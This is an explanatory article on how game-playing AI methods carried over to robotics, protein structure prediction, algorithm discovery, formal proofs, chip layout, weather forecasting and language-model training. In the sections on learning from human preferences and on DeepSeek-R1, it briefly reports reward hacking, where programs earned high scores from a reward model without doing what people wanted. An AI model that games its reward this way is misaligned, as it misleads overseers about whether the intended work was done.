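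Walking and racing suit this method because they share most of the features that make games easy to practise. Engineers can simulate a flying drone or a stiff leg on the ground fairly accurately. Speed and distance give a clear score, and the program receives part of it at every step rather than all at the end. Mistakes also show quickly, because a robot that steps badly falls within a second or two, whereas one that puts a plate in the wrong cupboard may get no sign of its mistake.

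### Robot athletes in 2026

Humanoids have since learned faster sports. The second World Humanoid Robot Games, held in Beijing in August 2026, included table tennis for the first time. At the opening ceremony, a humanoid rallied with the Olympic champion Ding Ning without remote control or a prepared script, according to Global Times' *Chinese robot rallies with Olympic champion Ding Ning* (2026). The rally lasted 20 exchanges. In The Beijing News' *对打几十拍，机器人练成了乒乓球能手* (2026), the leader of a competing team said that Ding had tried to keep the rally going, but that the robot had taken long steps to reach balls much wider than those in its training. Two robots had earlier rallied for 77 shots.

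A joint team from Peking University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence won the table tennis final 2–0, according to Zhang's *Humanoid robots take on table tennis challenge at WHRG* (2026). At the same Games, a humanoid from the Chinese company Galbot played singles tennis against Zheng Jie, a former champion. It returned forehands and backhands, and when it fell on its back chasing a high ball, it got up within seconds, according to Global Times' *China's Galbot robot takes on tennis star Zheng Jie* (2026).

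These robots have made Zaremba's remark about humanoids out of date, but they did not learn by trial and error alone. The table tennis robots all had the same type of body and started from a general program for movement, which the teams improved with reinforcement learning. The runners-up, from the University of Hong Kong, had recorded more than 100 hours of play by human coaches and professionals. A team from Tsinghua University also used recordings of people, and trained its robot first in simulation and then on the real machine. Beijing Daily's *不到一个月从“小白”到“高手” 人形机器人这样打好乒乓球* (2026) called the reinforcement learning self-play, but the team's captain described a simpler method that rewarded the robot for returning the ball and penalized it for missing.

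The robots also relied on ten high-speed cameras around the table, rather than onboard cameras, to track the play. This gave them something closer to the full view of the game that a Go program has, an advantage that a household robot would lack.

### From an instruction to a movement

Household objects are much harder to simulate than a ball or a drone. A shirt can fold in many ways, a drawer may stick, and each chore needs its own definition of success. Most recent progress has therefore come from imitation learning. A person controls the robot remotely while it records camera images and its movements, and a network learns to produce those movements from the images.

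Demonstrations alone would have to cover every object and every way of asking for it. Researchers reduce the number they need by starting with a network that has already learned from images and text on the internet, much as Zaremba had suggested. They call the result a vision-language-action model. Google DeepMind's RT-2, from 2023, was an early example, and it worked in a loop:

1. It converted the camera image and an instruction, such as "pick up the apple", into lists of numbers.
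2. The pretrained network processed both together, which allowed it to connect the word "apple" with the right part of the image.
3. It wrote out eight whole numbers, in the same way that a language model writes words. One said whether to stop, three gave the movement of the gripper, three gave its rotation and one said how far to open it.
4. The robot's software converted the numbers into distances and angles and moved the arm. The camera then took a new image and the loop began again.

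Each movement number ran from 0 to 255. If that range covered 10 centimetres either way, 192 would mean a movement of about 5 centimetres in one direction.

In tests with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and settings, RT-2 succeeded 62 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for the previous model, which had much less training on internet data. It could pick out a toy dinosaur when someone asked for an extinct animal. The internet data only helped it choose what to do, though, and it could not make kinds of movement that were missing from its demonstrations.

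RT-2 made at most about three decisions a second, too few for folding clothes. In 2024 the American company Physical Intelligence, co-founded by Sergey Levine of the 2016 grasping study, introduced a model called π0 that plans 50 small movements at a time. It starts with random values and improves them in ten steps:

new value = old value + 1/10 × the change the network predicts

Suppose the right movement is 2 centimetres and the random starting value is 6. The network should predict a change of −4, which the model applies in ten steps of −0.4 to reach 2. It does this for all the joints and all 50 movements at once, and the resulting motion is smooth enough for delicate work.

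### Tests in unfamiliar homes and workplaces

In April 2025, Physical Intelligence tested the next version, π0.5, in homes outside its training data. The company had trained it on about 400 hours of demonstrations from mobile robots in around 100 homes, along with data from other robots and the internet. In three new homes, the robots put dishes in the sink, clothes in a laundry basket and objects in drawers. Some cleaning tasks lasted 10 to 15 minutes. The model first generated a text description of the next small job, such as picking up a plate, and then produced the movements for it.

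The company also varied the number of homes in the training data. A model trained on data from about 100 homes did nearly as well in a new home as a model that had trained there. This was the best evidence so far that a robot could cope with the differences between homes that Hassabis had described. The result came from more varied demonstrations rather than self-play.

Robots were still unreliable. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania ran more than 300 trials of a version of π0 in their own laboratory, and it completed about 42 per cent of each task on average. In a 2025 competition with 50 simulated household tasks, the winning program, based on π0.5, scored 26 per cent, including credit for unfinished tasks.

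Reinforcement learning has returned as a way to make such robots faster and more dependable, because a program that only copies people does not learn from its own mistakes. In November 2025 Physical Intelligence described π*0.6, a model that learned from its mistakes. The robot attempted a task, and people took over when it went wrong. A second network estimated how close the robot was to finishing, and the company used those estimates to label each action as better or worse than expected. The company then trained the model on both kinds of action, with their labels, and prompted it to produce the better kind when the robot was working.

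This training more than doubled how much work the robots completed in a given time on some of the hardest tasks, and roughly halved their failures. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours, another folded unfamiliar clothes in a new home for more than two hours, and a third assembled boxes in a factory. Like the first AlphaGo, the robots trained on human examples before reinforcement learning, but they had to practise with physical materials such as coffee and cardboard.

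Some robots now combine the two approaches. In January 2026 the American company Figure showed a humanoid emptying and reloading a dishwasher in a four-minute run without human control. It had learned to balance and walk from recordings of people and through reinforcement learning in simulation, and a model that took in camera images directed the task. Another company, 1X, began taking orders for a $20,000 home humanoid in October 2025 and offered to have an employee control it remotely for chores it had not yet learned.

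### Verdicts on the robot forecasts

Robots can now walk using skills learned by trial and error in a simulator, and OpenAI's robot hand was trained with the same system as a game-playing program. But walking robots have no opponent to play against and usually do not search through future moves, so the verdict for learned locomotion is "arrived by another route". If the game method were defined more loosely, to require only reinforcement learning in a simulator, the verdict would be "arrived by the game method".

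Household help has "arrived in part", mainly through imitation learning and pretrained models. Robots have tidied kitchens and folded laundry in homes new to them, but these tests covered only a few homes and chores. None involved lifting, washing or dressing a person, and care of the elderly has "not arrived". Hassabis was right that household robots would have to learn, and so far they have learned mostly from people showing them what to do.

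## Science after AlphaGo: proteins, algorithms, proofs and weather

DeepMind's best-known scientific result is AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. In October 2017, Hassabis listed proteins among the problems that AlphaGo Zero's algorithm might be used on next. But AlphaFold learned from shapes that biologists had already measured, without self-play or tree search. DeepMind kept those methods for problems it could turn into games, such as multiplying matrices and proving theorems.

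### How AlphaFold 2 predicts a shape

Every two years, research teams compete in a contest called CASP to predict the shapes of proteins, which laboratories have measured but not yet published. DeepMind won in 2018 with the first AlphaFold. *Before and after AlphaFold2* explains that this version used a network to predict the distances between amino acids, then adjusted a structure until it fitted them. It gave the best answer for 25 of 43 test proteins, compared with three for the next best method, according to the Yale cell biologist James Rothman in *Starting at Go* (2023). But its median error was 6.6 ångströms (Å, ten-billionths of a metre), too large for most laboratory work. DeepMind started again, and for six months to a year the new system was worse than the old one.

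Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, describe the version that resulted, AlphaFold 2:

1. The program takes a protein's sequence of amino acids and searches databases for similar sequences, mostly from other organisms. It lines them up in a table with one sequence in each row.
2. It sets up a second table with an entry for every pair of amino acids in the protein, which comes to represent how the two are placed relative to each other.
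3. Both tables pass through 48 blocks of a neural network. In each block, information from the sequences updates the pairs, and information from the pairs affects how the network reads the sequences.
4. The last part of the network builds the shape. It treats each amino acid as a loose piece, starts with all of them at the same point, and moves and turns them into place.
5. The program feeds the result back through the network three more times. It then gives the coordinates of every atom heavier than hydrogen, with an estimate of how reliable each part is.

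The related sequences help because amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together over evolution. Suppose a positively charged amino acid at position 20 touches a negative one at position 90. A mutation that reverses one charge is more likely to survive if the other reverses too, so when two positions change together, it suggests that they are close in the folded protein. Geometry also limits the distances between amino acids. If amino acid A is 5 Å from B, and B is 6 Å from C, then A and C cannot be more than 11 Å apart. The designers made the network update its information about pairs of amino acids in groups of three so that it could learn such limits.

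At CASP in 2020, AlphaFold 2 had a median error of 0.96 Å along the protein's backbone, compared with 2.8 Å for the next best method. A carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide. David Baker's group at the University of Washington came second overall, with a summed score of 92.1 to AlphaFold 2's 244.0, according to *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*.

### What AlphaFold took from AlphaGo

The two programs have little in common beyond neural networks and supervised learning:

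| | AlphaGo | AlphaFold 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First training data | Moves by strong human players | Protein structures measured in laboratories |
| Training on its own output | Games against itself, which the rules scored | Its own predictions, if it was confident in them |
| What training rewarded or corrected | Winning or losing, and wrong predictions | The distance between predicted and measured atoms |
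| Looking ahead | Monte Carlo tree search | None |
| Simulator | The rules of Go | None |

The second row comes closest to a shared idea. DeepMind used a trained network to predict about 350,000 structures, kept the predictions the network was most confident in, and trained a new network on these and the measured structures together. This made the program considerably more accurate, but the process had no equivalent of winning a game, because a confident prediction could still be wrong. Jumper and colleagues also report that the network could reach high accuracy when trained on the measured structures alone.

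People and confidence did carry over from Go to science. In an interview that Rothman quotes, Hassabis said DeepMind began work on proteins almost as soon as its team returned from the match against Lee. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo team, co-authored the AlphaFold paper. John Jumper, who led the work on AlphaFold 2, applied to DeepMind after hearing rumours that it was moving into protein folding after Go. In *From games to biology and beyond* (2026), Hassabis recalls knowing from the moment AlphaGo won that the technology was ready for science. He was recalling this ten years later, but the date of the protein project supports his account.

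The evidence about computing and money is weaker. AlphaFold 2 trained for about 11 days on 128 cores of Google's TPU chips, which DeepMind had also used for its Go programs. AlphaZero used far more, with 5,000 TPUs generating its practice games. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, so DeepMind already had a rich owner when it beat Lee. The win may have made Google more willing to pay for protein research, but neither Hassabis nor Rothman gives evidence that it did.

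Some of the essential experience behind AlphaFold came from outside DeepMind's work on games. Hassabis had first heard about protein folding from friends at university in the 1990s, and Jumper had spent three years at D. E. Shaw Research, the laboratory that built Anton. *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network* reports that Baker's group came close to AlphaFold's accuracy within months. The group used ideas that DeepMind had presented at CASP, but did so without first building a Go program.

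### Prediction instead of simulation

IBM had planned to run Blue Gene for a year to simulate how one protein of 324 amino acids folds. AlphaFold 2 can predict the final shape of a protein of 384 amino acids in about a minute on one graphics processor, not counting the search for related sequences. It is faster because it doesn't calculate how the atoms move. It uses a force field, the kind of formula that IBM's simulations relied on, only to tidy the finished structure, and this does not make the prediction more accurate by the usual measures.

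The minute also does not include the work that made the training possible. Biologists had measured about 150,000 protein structures over several decades, and a single one could take months or years. IBM could not have trained AlphaFold 2 in 1999 because far fewer structures and related sequences were available then.

AlphaFold also answers only part of IBM's question, because it gives a protein's finished shape but not the order in which its parts come together. A simulation can show that order, as Anton's did for 12 small proteins. Rothman compares AlphaFold to Kepler's laws, which predicted the orbits of the planets before Newton explained them.

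### What the structure database has changed

DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute have published predicted structures for about 200 million proteins, nearly all those known at the time. Hassabis says more than 3 million researchers use the database, for work on topics such as malaria vaccines and enzymes that break down plastic. He and Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Baker.

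AlphaFold's largest effect has been on how projects begin. A biologist who once had to spend months measuring a protein can now look up its likely shape, check how reliable each part of the prediction is, and design an experiment around it. Laboratories that still measure structures use the predictions to help interpret X-ray and electron microscope data. Rothman wrote in 2023 that every laboratory he knew was using AlphaFold. Such wide use is a good sign that AlphaFold is useful, but it doesn't show how many discoveries the system has led to or how much sooner they came.

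In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (2026), a conversation with James Manyika, Hassabis describes the output of AlphaFold 2 (2021) as a static snapshot and says biologists need to understand how proteins move and interact. AlphaFold 3 predicts how pairs of molecules fit together, but a living cell has long chains of such interactions. AlphaFold 2 was also much less accurate when it found fewer than about 30 related sequences, or when a protein took its shape mainly from contact with other proteins.

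### Multiplying matrices as a game

DeepMind did use AlphaZero's method to look for faster algorithms. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and computers multiply matrices constantly, in graphics, engineering and neural networks. The ordinary way to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices takes eight multiplications:

c₁ = a₁b₁ + a₂b₃  
c₂ = a₁b₂ + a₂b₄  
c₃ = a₃b₁ + a₄b₃  
c₄ = a₃b₂ + a₄b₄

In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen showed how to multiply two 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of the usual eight. His method also reduces the work for much larger matrices, because each entry can stand for a block of a larger matrix and the same method works inside each block.

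Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, turned the search for such shortcuts into a single-player game. For 2 × 2 matrices, the board has 64 cells, one for each combination of an a, a b and a c. At the start, the eight combinations in the formulas above hold a 1 and the rest hold a 0. Each move is one multiplication. The player adds or subtracts some of the a's, does the same with some of the b's, multiplies the two results, and adds the product to one or more of the c's or subtracts it from them. The game then subtracts the resulting combinations from the board. The player loses one point per move, and the game ends when every cell is 0.

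The ordinary method clears one cell at a time and scores −8. Strassen's method scores −7, but it makes the board worse first:

| Move | Multiplication | Where the product goes | Cells not at 0 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (a₁ + a₄)(b₁ + b₄) | + c₁, + c₄ | 12 |
| 2 | (a₃ + a₄)b₁ | + c₃, − c₄ | 12 |
| 3 | a₁(b₂ − b₄) | + c₂, + c₄ | 12 |
| 4 | a₄(b₃ − b₁) | + c₁, + c₃ | 10 |
| 5 | (a₁ + a₂)b₄ | − c₁, + c₂ | 8 |
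| 6 | (a₃ − a₁)(b₁ + b₂) | + c₄ | 4 |
| 7 | (a₂ − a₄)(b₃ + b₄) | + c₁ | 0 |

The first move produces two terms that belong in the answer, a₁b₁ in c₁ and a₄b₄ in c₄, and six that don't. After five moves there are as many cells to clear as at the start. A player that simply tried to clear cells would never find this solution, so the program has to judge each position by how the game is likely to end from there.

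DeepMind's player, AlphaTensor, did this by combining a learned network with tree search, as AlphaZero had. Larger matrices usually allow more than a trillion moves, too many to list, so the network suggested a sample. DeepMind also trained it on 5 million puzzles with known solutions, each made by choosing moves at random and adding up their results to get the board. Training on both these puzzles and the real problem worked much better than training on either alone.

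AlphaTensor found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices with 47 multiplications, where Strassen's method needs 49. This works only in arithmetic with just 0 and 1, where 1 + 1 = 0. In ordinary arithmetic, its improvements included cutting the number of multiplications for a 4 × 5 matrix times a 5 × 5 matrix from 80 to 76. When Fawzi and colleagues changed the reward to include measured running time, AlphaTensor also found methods that ran faster on particular chips. These are modest gains on an old problem, but anyone can check the methods by multiplying out the formulas.

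### Faster sorting

In *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (2023), Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues applied the method to the routines that larger sorting programs call repeatedly to sort short lists. They treated writing a routine as a game in which each move adds one basic processor instruction. The unfinished program is run on test lists and earns rewards for putting items in the right places and for being short or fast.

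The player, AlphaDev, sorted three items with 17 instructions instead of 18, and five with 42 instead of 46. For four items it only matched the best existing program, at 28. In one case, it removed an instruction from a standard routine that calculated the smallest of three numbers, A, B and C. An earlier step had already ensured that B was no larger than C, so AlphaDev compared only A and B.

The maintainers of a widely used library for the programming language C++ adopted sorting routines based on AlphaDev's. The new routines were up to 70 per cent faster for lists of five items, but only about 1.7 per cent faster for lists of more than 250,000.

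Mankowitz and colleagues also tested whether they needed reinforcement learning. They ran a program that made random changes to an existing routine and usually kept the improvements. When it started from a nearly optimal routine, the program matched AlphaDev on lists of fixed length and used less computation. AlphaDev did better when both started from nothing, or when one routine had to handle lists of different lengths.

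### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics has many more problems with exact rules. In Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, a mathematician states a theorem and then applies commands called tactics. Each tactic changes what remains to be proved. In *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) treated proving a theorem as a game in which each tactic is a move that subtracts one point from the score.

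Suppose the aim is to prove that there is always a prime number larger than n. One possible tactic is to define p as the smallest factor above 1 of n! + 1, where n! means 1 × 2 × … × n. The program must then show that p is prime and that it is larger than n. When a proof splits into parts like this, the program has to complete all of them, and the score depends on the longest. If one part takes three more tactics and the other takes five, the score from that point is −5.

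DeepMind's AlphaProof used a network to suggest tactics and estimate how many more a proof would need, and a tree search to try the tactics out. The network first learned from a large body of mathematical text and code and about 300,000 examples from human proofs. In the main training, which followed AlphaZero's approach, AlphaProof attempted problems, Lean checked the results, and the network learned from the attempts that worked.

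A Go program can practise from the same empty board every time, but a program that practised on a single theorem would learn little about others. DeepMind therefore used a language model to translate about a million ordinary problems into some 80 million Lean statements. Many translations were inaccurate, but this did little harm because AlphaProof could practise by proving or disproving any valid statement.

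For the hardest problems, AlphaProof generated many variations, such as simpler versions, and trained on those before returning to the original. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, it solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest in the contest. Together with AlphaGeometry 2, which solved the geometry problem, it reached silver-medal standard. The contestants had nine hours over two days, while the computation took several days, so the result is stronger evidence about the quality of the proofs than about speed. Language models have since been applied to much harder mathematics.

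### Planning how to make a molecule

Segler, Preuss and Waller, working outside DeepMind, applied AlphaGo's search to chemistry soon after the match with Lee. Their aim in *Learning to Plan Chemical Syntheses* (2017) was a program that could work out how to make a given molecule from chemicals that chemists can buy or already know how to make. They acknowledged AlphaGo's influence in the title of an earlier version, *Towards "AlphaChem"*.

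The game begins with the target molecule. Each move runs a known type of reaction in reverse, replacing a molecule with simpler ones that could produce it. The program wins when every remaining molecule is one of about 424,000 available starting materials. One network generated possible reactions, another filtered out those unlikely to work, and a third quickly simulated the rest of a route to see whether it could succeed. The program chose which route to explore next using essentially the same formula as AlphaGo.

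Segler and colleagues trained the networks on 12.4 million published reactions rather than through self-play, because finding out whether a reaction works takes an experiment or a long calculation. Chemists rarely publish failures, so the researchers generated 100 million reactions they assumed would not work.

With a minute for each molecule, the program found routes for 92 per cent of 497 test molecules. An older search method with a hand-written scoring rule found routes for 4 per cent. A simpler search using the new networks reached 71 per cent, so most of the improvement came from the networks and a smaller part from the tree search.

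The researchers also showed 45 chemists pairs of routes to nine molecules without telling them which came from the program. The chemists chose the program's route 57 per cent of the time and the published one 43 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. This was impressive because chemists had long complained that such programs suggested absurd steps. But the 45 chemists judged the routes on paper, and someone had already made the published routes work. The program also could not plan the synthesis of complicated natural products, or reliably predict which of two mirror-image forms a reaction would produce.

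### The dispute over AlphaChip

Google also used reinforcement learning to arrange the parts of computer chips. Its system, later named AlphaChip, places large blocks such as memory on a grid, one at a time. Once all the blocks are placed, it receives a score based on the estimated length of the wiring and how crowded the chip is. Unlike AlphaGo, it has no opponent and does not use tree search. In a 2021 paper in Nature, the Google team reported that the system took under six hours to produce layouts as good as or better than those made by people.

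Other researchers disputed this. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, who first published their assessment in 2023 and later expanded it, compared AlphaChip with several alternatives in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*. One was simulated annealing, a technique from the 1980s that makes random changes to a layout and gradually becomes stricter about accepting those that make it worse. These are the results for one large processor:

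| | AlphaChip | Simulated annealing | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score used in training (lower is better) | 0.970 | 0.878 | 1.263 |
| Length of wiring | 33.2 m | 28.9 m | 25.9 m |
| Power | 4,569 mW | 4,512 mW | 4,470 mW |
| Total delay beyond the timing limits | 1,487 ns | 3,013 ns | 322 ns |

AlphaChip easily beat the human expert on the score it was trained to improve, but the expert's layout produced a better chip on every other measure. Cheng and colleagues found that the score was only weakly related to the quality of the finished chip. Simulated annealing produced shorter wiring than AlphaChip in seven of nine tests, while AlphaChip did better on timing in six. For the processor in the table, AlphaChip used about 24 times as much computing as simulated annealing.

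In *That Chip Has Sailed*, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) defended the original work, objecting that the critics' first study had not trained AlphaChip on other chips beforehand, had given it too little computing power and had used outdated chip technology. The critics' expanded study addressed most of these objections by using the pre-trained network that Google had released, training for twice as long as Google suggested and including more recent chip technology. It reached much the same conclusions as the first.

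Google's best evidence for AlphaChip is that it uses the system. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind opens up AlphaChip* reported the company's statement that AlphaChip had designed layouts for three generations of TPUs. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* calls these layouts "superhuman". Their use shows that they were good enough to manufacture, but not that another method would have done worse. Outsiders cannot settle whether AlphaChip outperforms other methods because Google has not released all its code and data. Cheng and colleagues knew of no published independent reproduction by November 2025.

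Researchers are still trying to improve the score. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) argues for learning the score from expert-made layouts. In another approach, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its language models had improved circuits used in the company's own chip.

### Exact rules and scores that anyone can check

AlphaTensor, AlphaDev and AlphaProof applied AlphaZero's method to problems without an opponent. They generated their own practice, searched ahead and learned from the results. They could do this because a computer could calculate the exact effect of every move and check the finished answer with little computation. A program can test whether a matrix formula gives the right products, and the proof checker Lean rejects any proof with a gap.

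Synthesis planning had no exact simulator, so its networks had to learn from published reactions. AlphaChip could calculate its score exactly, but the score was wrong, or at least incomplete. Both systems produced useful results, but it was much harder to tell how good they were.

In his conversation with Manyika, Hassabis gives three conditions for a problem that suits AI: a huge number of possible solutions, a clear objective, and either enough data or a simulator. A program with a simulator can practise, as AlphaZero did, while one with only data has to learn from examples, as AlphaFold did.

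### Weather and hurricanes

Conventional weather forecasts use the laws of physics to calculate how the atmosphere will change, which takes some of the world's largest computers. AI weather models instead learn these changes from large records of past weather. GraphCast, which DeepMind published in 2023, takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago and predicts its state six hours ahead. It then repeats the step from its own prediction until it has a ten-day forecast.

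This is supervised learning, because the records show what the weather did next. The model does not choose actions, so it has no moves to search through and no game to win. It still depends on physics, because its training data came from a reconstruction of past weather in which scientists used a conventional physical model to fill the gaps between observations.

Hurricanes are a demanding public test of AI forecasting because the forecasts come out before anyone knows where the storm will go. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025. In that year's Atlantic season, DeepMind's hurricane model was among the most accurate at predicting storm paths and clearly beat the main American physics-based model. One season has too few storms to show how large the advantage will be in other years, but more accurate path forecasts help towns decide whether to evacuate.

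In 2016 Silver and Hassabis hoped to help with climate modelling, which is a different task from weather forecasting. Researchers can train a weather model on thousands of past storms and check its forecasts within days. A climate model has to project conditions decades ahead, in an atmosphere with more carbon dioxide than any in the training records, and researchers can't check those projections for years.

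### Verdicts on the science forecasts

DeepMind was right to hope that its game-playing method would extend to other hard problems. In its forecasts of 2016 and 2017, it named proteins and climate, but the method later worked best on sorting, matrix multiplication and formal proofs, which it had not named.

| Field | Verdict in December 2026 | Main method |
|---|---|---|
| Protein structures | Arrived by another route | Supervised learning from measured structures |
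| Faster algorithms | Arrived by the game method | Learned networks, practice and tree search |
| Olympiad proofs in Lean | Arrived by the game method | The same, after training on text and human proofs |
| Planning chemical syntheses | Arrived in part | Tree search with networks trained on published reactions |
| Chip layout | Arrived in part | Reinforcement learning without tree search |
| Weather forecasting | Arrived by another route | Supervised learning from past weather |
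| Climate modelling | Arrived in part | Supervised learning, alongside physical models |

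## Language models and the return of reinforcement learning

The only timeframes Hassabis gave in 2016 were for phone assistants. He told Byford on 10 March that users would notice small improvements in two to three years and a large change in four to five years or more. The next day, Android Authority's *Google's DeepMind AI wants to make your smartphone virtual assistant better* (2016) applied his ideas to Google Now, the assistant then on Android phones. Hassabis believed such assistants would have to be general and learn "from the ground up".

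The small improvements came slightly earlier than predicted. In October 2017 Google Assistant got a more natural voice from WaveNet, a DeepMind network trained on recordings to produce speech one tiny slice of sound at a time. The new voice did not improve the assistant's ability to understand users.

Most people first noticed the large change when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, or soon after. The chatbot could discuss almost any subject, draft letters and write short programs, and it had an estimated 100 million users within two months. Its release came six years and eight months after the interview, which was later than "five years" but within "five-plus", since that had no upper limit. Phone versions came later. OpenAI released an iPhone app in May 2023, and in February 2024 Google began letting Android users replace Google Assistant with Gemini, its own language model. Hassabis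 was roughly right about the timing, and right that assistants would have to learn, though they learned mostly from text.

### Predicting the next word

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During the first and longest stage of training, called pretraining, the model reads a passage and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training then compares the prediction with the token that did come next and applies a penalty:

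penalty = −log₂(probability the model gave to the actual next token)

Dwarkesh Patel, host of the Dwarkesh Podcast, described a model with a 100,000-token vocabulary that has to continue "The sky is". Before training, it might give "blue" a probability of 1 in 100,000, for a penalty of 16.6. If training raises the probability to one half, the penalty falls to 1. Every token in the passage provides a correction like this, with the largest corrections where the model was most wrong.

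Patel compared this with learning the same thing by trial and error. A model told only whether each guess was right would need about 100,000 random guesses on average to reach "blue", and each wrong guess would rule out just one possibility. Seeing the right word provides 16.6 bits of information here, while a random guess provides an average of about 0.00018 bits, so reinforcement learning is far too inefficient for learning a language from scratch.

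Pretraining also gives a model broad knowledge, because the text covers so many subjects. Predicting the next word of a recipe takes some knowledge of cooking, and predicting the next line of a proof takes some mathematics. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. AlphaGo learned from 30 million positions, all from Go, and self-play could have produced billions more without adding anything about medicine or law. Pretraining needs no simulator, opponent or score, since people have already written the text.

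A language model trained only to predict text makes an awkward assistant. It continues a text in a likely way, so it may follow a question with more questions, as on an exam page. To make models answer helpfully, developers adopted a method first tested on video games.

### Learning what people prefer

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted to train programs on tasks for which nobody could write down a good score. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of short clips of a program's behaviour and asked which they preferred. A second network, the reward model, learned to give each clip a reward (R) that would predict the choice:

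chance that a person prefers A = e^R(A) ÷ (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

If the reward model gives clip A a reward of 2 and clip B a reward of 1, it predicts a 73 per cent chance that the person will choose A. If the person chooses B, training lowers A's reward and raises B's. Meanwhile, the program practises by reinforcement learning, using the reward model's output as its score.

This worked on Atari games and simulated robots, although people judged less than 1 per cent of what the programs did. With about an hour of human time, Christiano and colleagues could also teach new behaviours, such as backflips by a simulated one-legged robot. Atari games made a good test because they already have a score, which the researchers could hide from the program during training and use afterwards to check the result.

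A year later, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) combined human preferences with demonstrations by human players in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. Without using the games' own scores, the combination beat imitation alone in seven of nine games and reached a superhuman level in two. They also found cases of reward hacking, in which a program earns a high reward from the reward model without doing what people wanted.

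OpenAI also combined imitation with reinforcement learning to train language models. For InstructGPT, which it described in early 2022, people wrote good answers for the model to imitate and then ranked the model's own answers. OpenAI trained a reward model on these rankings and used it to guide reinforcement learning. It trained ChatGPT in much the same way.

Research on games therefore contributed to modern assistants, mainly as a place to test an idea, but that idea was not the one behind the wins at Go. ChatGPT's training used no self-play or tree search, its rewards came from people's opinions, and most of its knowledge came from pretraining. The verdict on the predicted step change in phone assistants is "arrived by another route".

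### Rewards that a program can check

Opinions are a poor guide to whether a long calculation is correct. In mathematics and programming, a program can instead compute the reward by checking the final answer or running the code on tests. This is called a verifiable reward. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first of the "reasoning models", which write out long working before they answer. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning but gave few details.

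DeepSeek published a full method four months later. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started from the pretrained V3 model and gave it problems with known answers, but no examples of how to solve them. They called the resulting model R1-Zero. For each problem, it wrote several answers, and a program rewarded the correct ones. The training then scored each answer against the rest of its group:

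score = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose the model writes four answers to a problem and only the first is correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation, which measures how far the rewards spread around the average, is 0.433:

| Answer | Reward | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 1 | (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = 1.73 |
| B (wrong) | 0 | (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = −0.58 |
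| C (wrong) | 0 | −0.58 |
| D (wrong) | 0 | −0.58 |

Training makes the tokens in A more likely and those in B, C and D less likely. If two of the four answers had been correct, the scores would have been 1 and −1, so a correct answer counts for more when it is rare. If all four had been right or all four wrong, every reward would have equalled the average, and the model would have learned nothing from that problem.

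DeepSeek used 16 answers per problem and gave a second, equally weighted reward for putting them in the required format. In total, R1-Zero wrote about 5.3 million answers, close to the 4.9 million games AlphaGo Zero played in three days. Guo and colleagues tested it on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students in which every answer is a whole number. Its accuracy rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, far above the average human competitor's. When it answered each question 16 times and gave its most common answer, it reached 86.7 per cent.

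R1-Zero's answers also grew longer during training. It increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, although nobody had shown it how. But its answers were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek added supervised examples and some training on preferences.

Some of the contest problems might have been in the pretraining text, so the 2025 contest, held after the training, is a fairer test. R1 solved 75 per cent of it. Guo and colleagues also acknowledge that the web pages used to train V3 included many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 could have learned to reason from those. To address this, they used reinforcement learning to train a small mathematical model from August 2024, before o1 existed. It scored 22.3 per cent on the 2024 contest, compared with 7.9 per cent for a version with ordinary training. This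 suggests that reinforcement learning can produce such reasoning without examples from an earlier reasoning model, though the gain was much smaller than R1's.

The method still depends heavily on pretraining. In DeepSeek's first experiments, two smaller models failed to improve meaningfully and tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. Patel's comparison helps explain why a capable starting model matters. An attempt at a problem that a model solves 15.6 per cent of the time gives about 0.6 bits of information, thousands of times more than a random guess at "blue". AlphaGo Zero could start from random moves because every game of Go has a winner, but a language model that wrote random tokens would almost never solve a contest problem, so it would have almost no successes to learn from.

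It also depends on a checker that the model cannot exploit. DeepSeek avoided reward models for mathematics and code because it had seen them lead to reward hacking. For the same reason, it used preference-based rewards only in the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's last training stage. It had no reliable checker for tasks such as writing and relied mainly on supervised examples. There is also no quick way to check a choice of cancer treatment, the problem on which Watson failed.

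### Why the tree search stayed behind

DeepSeek also tried to copy more of AlphaGo's method. It had the model divide its answers into steps, used Monte Carlo tree search to look for good sequences of steps, and trained the model on the answers it found. A value network estimated how promising each unfinished answer was. The search could improve a finished model's answers, but DeepSeek could not get the model to keep improving by training on its own searches.

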